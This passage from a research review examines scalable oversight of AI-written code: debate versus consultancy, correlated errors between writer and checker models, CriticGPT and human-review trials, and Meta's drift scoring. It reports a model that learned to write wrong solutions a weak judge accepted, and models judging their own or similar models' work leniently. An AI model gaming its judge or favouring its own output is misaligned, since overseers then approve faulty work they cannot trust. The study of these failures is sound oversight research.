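Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy, and this includes a person who decides whether to merge a change after reading only the agent's summary. Khan and colleagues' figures probably exaggerate the danger, though, because their consultants were assigned the wrong answer half the time, while a coding agent usually believes its patch works.

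Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics and coding, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. A checking model that can open the whole repository is like a judge who has all the debaters' information. Someone who reads a condensed report and not the diff is more like Khan and colleagues' judges, who hadn't read the story.

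### Newer tests of debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format closer to code review. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge stopped accepting wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two.

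The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge mostly summarised the critique. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation fits what Guo and colleagues saw when reviewers believed unchecked warnings.

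Elasky and colleagues used the same strong model as proposer and critic, and only the judge was weaker. Their result therefore supports using a capable checker to advise a less capable judge, such as a busy person, but it doesn't support using a small model as the critic.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as judges on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, which explains the low starting point, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance.

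Debate may be more useful in training than in a single review. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that decided its rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

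The critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left some critiques too short to explain a subtle fault. The same tradeoff applies to a checker that reports to a person, and a counterexample that the person can run takes very few words.

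## Do the writer and the checker miss the same faults?

A second reviewer adds nothing if it misses every fault the first one missed. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of faults might catch 91% between them, or only 70%, depending on how much their misses overlap. The same applies to a writer and a checker, because most of the faults that reach the checker are ones the writer overlooked.

### How often two reviewers both miss a fault

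Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of faults. If their misses are independent, so that knowing what one missed doesn't help predict what the other missed, the share of faults that both miss is p². The correlation r between their misses is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same faults.

To combine the two, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. A reviewer's scores then have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two reviewers' scores is the share of faults that both miss, minus p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance when both variances are equal, so the covariance is r·p(1 − p), and therefore:

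share that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, this is 0.09 + 0.21r:

| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

The last column is more useful when a checker reviews a writer's code. At a correlation of 0.5, a checker that misses 30% of all faults misses 65% of those the writer overlooked. A team that had tested the checker on a general collection of faults would expect it to miss only 30%.

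Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for reviewers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A more different reviewer isn't always a better one. Suppose the first reviewer misses 30% of faults and the second, a weaker model, misses 50%, with a correlation of only 0.2 between their misses. Together they would miss 19.6% of faults, about the same as two reviewers that each miss 30% with a correlation of 0.5. If the second reviewer were instead a stronger model that misses 15%, the pair would miss only 12.7%, even with a correlation of 0.5.

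### Similar mistakes among capable models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Stanford's HELM leaderboard (71 models), compared with 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models), the figures were 42% and 13%.

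Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often when wrong if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would probably also agree on more than a third of their mistakes. So the way companies build their models doesn't explain all of the agreement above chance. But a team that relies on a checker will still miss these shared mistakes, whatever their cause.

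In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between models, adjusting for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors are independent, since both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Their metric, CAPA, divides the agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the two models agree on 91% of the questions, the score is (91 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.5. In this simple case, the score equals r. The full metric also handles questions with several options and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

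Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models' mistakes were more alike on both benchmarks.

The explanation for this trend is only preliminary. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture didn't seem enough to avoid it. Companies may be training their models with much the same material and methods, but neither study establishes this.

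Models also gave more generous marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues asked models to judge free-text answers without an answer key. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for one of Meta's large Llama models, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, similarity still predicted higher marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

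### What mixing model families fixes

Teams often try to avoid shared mistakes by taking the writer and the checker from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested a simple form of this in November 2026, using 15 open-weight models from five families. Two models judged the same claims, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one. For the main comparison, they took each model's judgments from *probes* rather than from its written answers. Probes are simple classifiers, which the researchers had trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

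With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula makes this less surprising. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If each model instead accepts 15% of false claims and the correlation stays at 0.36, that share falls to 6.8%. Two of the five families also contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families still gained at most about one percentage point.

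The share of false claims that both models accepted varied far more than that between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A team would therefore learn more from testing a particular writer and checker together than from knowing that they come from different companies.

Shared errors are hard to detect in use because both models give the same answer. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models label both claims true, they must share an error, which this test reveals without an answer key. However, the test misses the error if both models have the facts exactly backwards, because their answers are still consistent.

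The models judged short statements and passages, and any reasoning mode was switched off. A code checker can search the repository and run the program, which gives it more chances to find faults the writer missed.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Most of this evidence comes from questions and claims, but engineers have worried about shared faults in code for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote on their outputs. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because programmers had read an ambiguous specification the same way.

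In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 12 models on 224 contest-style problems. They compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if each program fails three of ten tests, they would share an average of 3 × 3 / 10, or 0.9, failures by chance. In about 66% of pairs, the overlap was too large to attribute to chance. For unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, this rose to 72%.

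Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. Even so, the same-model groups were more reliable, at 94%. This is probably because more of the strongest models' programs passed the initial screening, so those models made up more of the same-model groups. Here too, the models' accuracy may have mattered more than their diversity.

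Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in ways that were less like other models' failures, while weaker models tended to make the same simple errors. On this point their results differ from those of Goel and Kim and their colleagues, so it is unclear whether the trend towards similar mistakes holds for code. Nogueira and colleagues also used models that were small or old by current standards.

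Their experiment also compares writers only with other writers, by the inputs their programs failed on. A checker that would have written the same bug does seem more likely to find the code reasonable and miss the bug in someone else's program, but the experiment didn't test that.

### A fresh context, a different role and a different model

To separate the checker from the writer, a team can give the same model a fresh context or a different role, such as looking for an input that breaks the change. It can also use a different model, which may have different knowledge.

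*When Does a Second Model Help?*, from October 2026, tests versions of all of these. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and each contained five of the 150 planted errors. The results below use F1, a single score that combines precision and recall:

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
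| Claude, second review in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, subagent with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

The Claude reviews come from *Cross-Context Review*, so they aren't new evidence that a fresh session does better than a second review in the original session. The fresh session wasn't clearly better than the first review. It found mostly the same errors as self-review, and the two overlapped about as much as two runs of the same setup, so these reviews give little sign that a fresh context changes which errors the model finds.

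A different model did find different errors. Together, one review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 64. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They missed 65 of the same errors, a correlation of about 0.31.

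However, the extra 21 errors may not come from the difference between the models, because GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. On the artefacts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, came from a different company than the writer but had no advantage over Claude reviewing its own work. This fits the formula, in which a weak second reviewer can cancel out the benefit of using a different model.

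Using another model also introduced its own kind of false alarm. By a rough keyword count, about 7% of the outside models' false alarms were claims that some tool or feature didn't exist, perhaps because the reviewer's training data didn't cover it. The evidence for using a different model also came mostly from the tutorials. On the ten code modules, Claude in a fresh session had a higher F1 than any outside reviewer.

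These results call for a lot of caution. The study has one author, Song Tae-Eun, who used Claude to plant the errors, produce the baseline reviews and help write the analysis. Song left out one run of self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check. The comparison of 85 with 64 also uses each arrangement's best result. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

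The scoring is another weakness, because an automatic matcher could credit a reviewer for naming the right line even if it described the wrong problem. Jin and Chen show that this is a real risk. When the models in their study correctly rejected a buggy program, they identified the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Song's experiment is therefore weak evidence for adding a capable model from another company. CRBugBench doesn't strengthen the case, because combining different models there did no better than combining runs of one model.

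There is even less evidence that just giving the same model a different role makes its misses more independent. OpenAI relies on this kind of separation, since its writer and reviewer are the same underlying model. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, asking for an unconventional solution or step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Those prompts were for writing code. Instructions for reviewing it may matter more because they can direct a model to something it would otherwise have skipped, although they can't give it facts it doesn't know.

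### Do models prefer their own work?

A checker might also be lenient towards code from its own model. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models tested on Epoch AI's own work tasks preferred their output to better human work. The tasks, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, include graphic design and planning research projects, where quality is partly a matter of judgement. The result suggests that a model shouldn't be left to decide whether its own work is good enough, but it doesn't measure how often a model overlooks its own bugs.

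Self-preference is easy to overstate, because a strong model that always picks its own answers over a weak model's may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) both criticise earlier measurements for failing to separate bias from real differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* instead compares the score a model gives its own answer with a separate judgement of how good the answer is.

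For code, a model's preference for its own work looks small and depends partly on style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time without knowing who wrote either. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63% and 64% of the time, so Claude favored its own code by only about 11 points more than they did. Much of that difference came from Claude's preference for documentation. When only one of the two programs had a written description of what it did, Claude usually chose that one, even when neither program was its own. After the researchers removed such style differences, no model had a significant preference for its own code. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

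An older comparison, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), examined whether models overrated the correctness of their own functions. Of its five most reliable judges, only GPT-4 judged its own code more leniently than other models' code, and only slightly. More generally, the models tended to overrate code regardless of who wrote it.

Shared error may also explain what looks like favouritism. In a comment on the forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a reader points out that judging an answer often means working out one's own answer and comparing the two. A second run of the same model will tend to reach the same answer, right or wrong, and so approve it. If that is the main cause, hiding which model wrote the code won't help. Asking the checker for an input that makes the code fail might help, because it then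 has to do more than compare answers.

### Checking against an outside specification

Zietsman (2026) argues that adding more model reviewers doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is that a reviewer with only the code can check whether the code is consistent with itself, but not whether it does what somebody wanted. Zietsman proposes writing an executable specification first, as scenarios that the computer can run as tests. For example, one scenario might be that, given ten items and five to a page, the second page shows items six to ten. Model reviewers would then check only what the scenarios can't cover, such as the program's structure.

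Zietsman tried this on small Python functions with one planted bug each. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule wrong for century years. Claude found all of them in every run without a specification, so checking code this way isn't entirely circular. Code can contain evidence of its faults, and models have seen many common faults.

The other experiments used bugs that break the conventions of a particular trade. In the last one, four reviewers each examined five functions five times:

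| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

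The rule requires a 30-minute fuel reserve for jets and a 45-minute one for piston aircraft, but the fuel function swapped the two. Claude identified the swapped values as the official ones in all five runs. A team that added Gemini would have caught this error. But none of the four models had learned the rule about diagnosis codes, so adding more reviewers like them wouldn't have helped there.

The scenarios caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote them to target bugs whose location was already known, so the result is weak evidence of how well specifications work in practice. There were also few functions, and two of the four reviewers were based on Anthropic's models.

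In the second experiment, the functions' written descriptions accidentally stated the correct convention at first, and Zietsman had to remove it because the reviewer was just comparing the code with the description. So a specification doesn't have to be executable to help a checker. One accurate sentence may be enough, although a test gives the same result every time.

A specification helps most when the code looks plausible and a reviewer can tell it is wrong only by knowing what it was meant to do. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether or not it saw the original request, which seems to suggest that a specification doesn't help. But many of the planted errors were contradictions or factual mistakes that a reviewer could spot in the artefact itself.

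The argument is weaker if a model also writes the specification. Suppose Claude had written the fuel function, and a second run of Claude had then written the scenario from memory. The scenario would probably have required 45 minutes for jets. The faulty code would then pass, and a correct version would fail. Zietsman cites research on test generation which found that model-written tests tended to repeat the errors of the model that wrote them.

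A different model might know the rule, as Gemini did here, but the team could not tell which model to believe without checking the published rule. A model can still turn that rule into scenarios if it works from the text rather than from memory, and a person can then compare two numbers with the official ones without reading the rest of the code. No model has seen a company's private policy in training, so someone who knows the policy has to supply it.

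## Do machine-written reviews and summaries help the person who reads them?

The person who reads a checker's report might dismiss a correct finding, believe a false one, or stop looking for faults that the report leaves out. Two experiments from 2024 compared reviewers who were given machine-written criticism with reviewers who had none. In one, the criticism made people's reviews more complete. In the other, people found the same share of planted issues with or without it.

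### CriticGPT

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who rate its models' answers. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, so if raters miss a fault in a piece of code, the model learns to write more code like it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on short pieces of code and attach each comment to the lines it concerned.

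Raters need to know what is wrong with code to judge a comment on it, so the researchers paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each included the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.

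The researchers trained another model to predict the overall ratings, and trained CriticGPT to score well with that model. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. To control the balance, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of:

predicted rating + bonus × number of comments

Suppose one candidate has three comments and a predicted rating of 2.0, and another has six comments and a rating of 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter one scores higher, 2.3 to 2.0, but with a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does, 3.2 to 2.9.

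One task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function worked out the file's full path and checked that it started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT commented that this was insecure because somebody could give another directory a similar name. For example, the function would open `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, which starts with `/safedir` but is in a different directory.

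The comment also mentioned symbolic links, which are directory entries that lead to a file somewhere else. It suggested comparing the two paths with `os.path.commonpath`, which does distinguish `/safedir` from `/safedir_old`. But this wouldn't stop a link inside `/safedir` that leads out of it, because the code never checks where a link leads. A second comment objected that the function could open files only for reading, and warned vaguely of vulnerabilities. A person reading this critique would have to sort out one serious fault, a partial repair and an exaggerated complaint.

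### People, the critic and both together

The human reviewers were contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, which they could run. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time, without knowing who had written each one. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. They think some people could surely outperform the model.

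In the team condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments but added them less often. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. But they weren't more complete than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments.

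Raters preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by an unaided person 60% of the time, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone. Removing false claims evidently didn't make a critique much more appealing to raters, though it would matter to a developer who has to investigate each claim.

These ratings measure the quality of a critique, not whether it leads to a better decision. To test decisions, the researchers showed contractors two solutions to a hard contest problem, one of which failed its tests, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Comments from an early critic made no significant difference. The researchers had generated many solutions to find a correct one, and they suspect that a single critique used too little computation to find the faults in the others.

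### A trial with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave developers whole programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a to-do list and a converter between number systems. They planted 48 issues across 12 versions of the programs. Most were problems of structure or documentation, and about a fifth of those in Java and a third of those in Python were faults in what the program did. The 29 developers had 11 years of programming experience on average. They completed 72 reviews, divided equally between three conditions:

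| Measure | No machine review | Review by ChatGPT | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Time, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
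| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

For the last condition, the researchers wrote the review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants it was generated automatically. This review simulated a future tool that finds everything.

Reviewers who started with a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the places it had pointed to. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the reviewers added few of the others. Reviewers who started without a ChatGPT review commented on a wider range of lines but found the same share of planted issues.

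Most of the additional issues in the ChatGPT condition were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the others ChatGPT raised. For instance, ChatGPT suggested adding comments to code that was already clear. But it missed a planted fault that made the number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal, so 255 would come out as 377 instead of FF.

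A review that listed every planted issue saved reviewers no time. They still had to find each place in the code and check the comment, and they couldn't know that the list was complete. They were right to keep looking, in a sense, because they started with a list of four issues and submitted 9.6 on average. Even a perfect review can save time only if reviewers have good reason to stop looking once they have checked it.

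With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Tufano and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's review barely changed the odds of finding a planted issue, but their standard error implies a 95% interval from about half to twice the odds without the review. The differences in time weren't statistically significant either. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the review helped, but it doesn't show that such reviews are useless.

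### Why the two results differ

The quality of the critic probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on thousands of rated critiques, many about code with planted bugs like those in its test. Tufano and colleagues used ordinary ChatGPT with a one-sentence request for a detailed review. CriticGPT found more bugs than the people it was helping, whereas ChatGPT's reviews were no better than the developers could do alone.

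CriticGPT also had a more suitable task. It commented on a single block of code that answered a stated question, so it could check the code against that question. Tufano and colleagues gave ChatGPT a whole program without asking about any particular requirement, and many of the issues they planted, such as an overly long method, were matters of judgement.

The measures also differed. OpenAI's raters judged how complete a critique was, which tends to reward longer critiques. Tufano and colleagues counted how many of the planted issues appeared in the final review. They also counted all issues reported, and on that measure ChatGPT's help looks impressive too, raising the average from 7.7 to 11.8.

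Time explains less of the difference, since unaided reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes in OpenAI's experiment and about 40 in the other. The strict 20-minute limit applied only to the contest problems, where people also couldn't run the code and the critic didn't help.

In both experiments, people kept much of what the machine gave them and added little. Their reviews were therefore about as complete as the machine's, which was an improvement only when the machine was the better reviewer. This suggests that current checkers should help more than ChatGPT did in 2024, since Claude Opus 5 finds almost two-thirds of the faults that human reviewers missed in CRBugBench. But people who follow a better checker would still tend to miss the faults it misses.

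Neither experiment used a recent model, and there is little direct evidence about recent ones. Farrag had models judge the explanations that newer checkers gave when they correctly rejected a program, and nearly all the explanations identified the planted bug. He didn't time developers to see whether the explanations saved them work. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues still listed as an open question which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written pull requests.

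### Field data from Beko and Meta

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examines a review bot based on GPT-4 at the home appliance company Beko. The researchers analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 from after the bot was introduced. Developers marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as "Resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change. However, the company required a label on every comment, and the researchers acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "Resolved" when another label fitted better.

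The average pull request took 5 hours 52 minutes to close before the bot arrived and 8 hours 20 minutes afterwards. The average hides large differences between projects:

| Project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
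| AI platform | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Pull requests on the management platform closed in half the time, but human comments also fell by more than three-quarters. The bot may have dealt with the problems before anyone reviewed the code, or people may have stopped looking for them. The bot's reviews seem unlikely to have been good enough to leave people with nothing to add, because the few developers who rated them on that project gave them 2.7 out of 5, the lowest score of the three projects. One Beko developer worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported any problem.

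The study can't settle this because it didn't count the faults that got through. It also compares two periods, and other things may have changed between them.

Meta avoided that problem by running a randomised trial, reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). Randomly chosen engineers had a feature in which a model proposed a patch in response to each reviewer's comment. Reviewers with the feature spent 5.5% longer looking at each change because they felt responsible for checking the patch as well as the original code. In a second trial, the slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the patch to the code's author but collapsed it for the reviewer, who could still open it.

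Other field evidence is older or measures something else. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a study by Steenhoek and colleagues in which 17 professional developers tried a security tool on their own companies' code. Only 18% of its alerts and 25% of its proposed fixes were useful without significant problems. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) summarises a case study in which developers generally preferred AI-led reviews, although this depended on how well they knew the codebase and how serious the change was. We can't infer from this preference whether they caught more faults.

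### Faults, summaries and decisions

So far, the machine's output has been a list of suspected faults. A condensed report may instead summarise what changed, or identify what a person needs to decide, and these can fail in different ways. Suppose an agent adds this code to an online shop:

```python
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        return service.charge(payment_id=uuid4(), amount=total)
    except Timeout:
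        pass
raise PaymentFailed()
```

The code tries a payment up to three times if the payment company's service is slow to respond, and `uuid4()` creates a new random number for each attempt. If the service takes the money but responds too late, the shop charges the customer again under a new number, and the service cannot recognise the repeat.

| Kind of report | What it might contain |
|---|---|
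| Summary of the change | "Tries a payment up to three times when the service times out. Raises an error if every attempt fails. All tests pass." |
| List of suspected faults | "A customer can pay twice. Each attempt creates a new payment number, so the service can't detect a repeat." |
| Guide to decisions | "After a timeout, should the shop try again automatically or first ask the service whether the payment went through?" |

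Every sentence in the summary is true, but the summary omits the most important fact. A reader would probably approve the change, and checking each sentence against the code wouldn't reveal the problem. The list of faults is more useful here, provided the checker found the fault. The guide to decisions doesn't require certainty about the service, but the checker must still detect that a timeout leaves the outcome unknown.

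People increasingly want to review code for its intent. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 71% of the developers surveyed agreed that their reviewing was shifting towards concerns such as intent and design. Some interviewees were comfortable with this because they trusted an AI reviewer to clear up many defects first. But in the payment code, as in the Django guard, the intent is sensible and the danger is in one detail.

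### Meta's reports on intent and risk

Meta has built a system called ARCTIC that combines several kinds of report. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) distinguish a summary, which describes what changed, from an intent, which explains why. In their example, the summary is that someone added a five-second timeout to a call to an outside service, and the intent is to stop the program from hanging when the service doesn't respond.

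ARCTIC infers the intent behind a code change from the developer's conversation with the coding agent and from related documents. A separate step lists what the code does, using the diff but not the agent's description of the change. A model then compares the list with the intent and gives a "drift" score from 0, where the code matches the intent, to 100. The comparison can show that an agent ignored an instruction or made a risky change that nobody requested.

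The score agreed well with human judgements at the extremes but was unreliable in the middle, where it put only 35% of moderate-drift cases in the correct band out of five. The score also depends on the list of what the code does. If the list for the payment code contains only "retries payments after a timeout", the list matches the intent exactly and the score will be low.

Another part of ARCTIC, called Spotlight, picks out a few regions of the diff that most need a person's attention. On 208 changes with known issues, one of its top five findings was at the location of a real defect in only 9.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for Meta's previous automated reviewer. These figures probably understate both tools' accuracy, because the benchmark counted only issues that human reviewers had raised. Still, a person who read only the highlighted regions would miss most of those issues.

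Meta also lets some authors merge a change without another person's prior review if drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing. The published results allow a rough estimate of how much less likely a change is to have an issue when Spotlight doesn't flag it. Spotlight flagged something in about 58% of the changes with known issues and, by subtraction, in about 38% of the clean ones. If 20 of 100 changes have an issue, it would flag nothing in about 8 of those 20 and 50 of the other 80. About 14% of the unflagged changes would then have an issue, compared with 20% of all changes, which is a small improvement given that the result can let a change skip prior review.

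Maddila and colleagues attributed no defects to these self-reviewed changes after the spring 2026 rollout, but Meta reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Teams chose whether to join, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and without the number of reverts it is hard to know whether chance explains the gap. Still, changes that had passed a useful filter should have needed fewer reverts than ordinary changes.

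Showing authors the drift score had a more encouraging result. Authors who saw the score reduced drift between two versions of a change by 5.8 points more than those who didn't. The effect is uncertain because these authors had also chosen to use the new interface, and one of the two statistical tests fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

### Translating the code instead of summarising it

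*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) translates code into English mostly with fixed rules, which avoids some of the omissions in a summary. The method is named after literate programming, Donald Knuth's idea of writing programs for people to read.

Their system matches each kind of Python statement to a form of English sentence. A loop becomes a sentence starting "For each", and conditions and values carry over. A model writes short phrases only for parts that would otherwise be hard to read, such as library calls, and the rules still preserve each call's inputs. For the payment code, the translation would keep the new payment number inside the loop, but the reader would still need to understand why that matters.

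To find out whether people could spot faults by reading an English version of a program, the researchers examined about 400 bugs in programs by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two programmers judged that the English version exposed more than 80% of them. Most of the others involved details of Python or its libraries. Nearly half of the exposed bugs arose because the request was unclear and the model made a plausible guess.

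A full translation is as long as the code, so the system also directs the reader's attention:

1. It links each requirement in the request to the sentences that describe the matching code.
2. A model looks for missing steps, unrequested steps and differences in detail.
3. The user sees each suspicious sentence with a specific question, such as whether the program should discard invalid records or report an error.
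4. A model repairs the code according to the answers.
5. Automatic tools check the repaired code for some remaining faults.

The share of programs that passed every test rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the benchmark. However, most of the "users" in this experiment were language models that could see the correct solution when they answered. A real user may not know what the answer should be.

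The trial with real people had eight participants, half of them with little programming experience. Each used four systems on eight tasks that the original code failed. The new system did better than the other three. One of those asked questions before writing the code, another showed examples of the code's behaviour, and the third added comments for participants to edit. Participants also said the new system helped them understand the code better. Each system had only 16 attempts, so the evidence is promising but weak.

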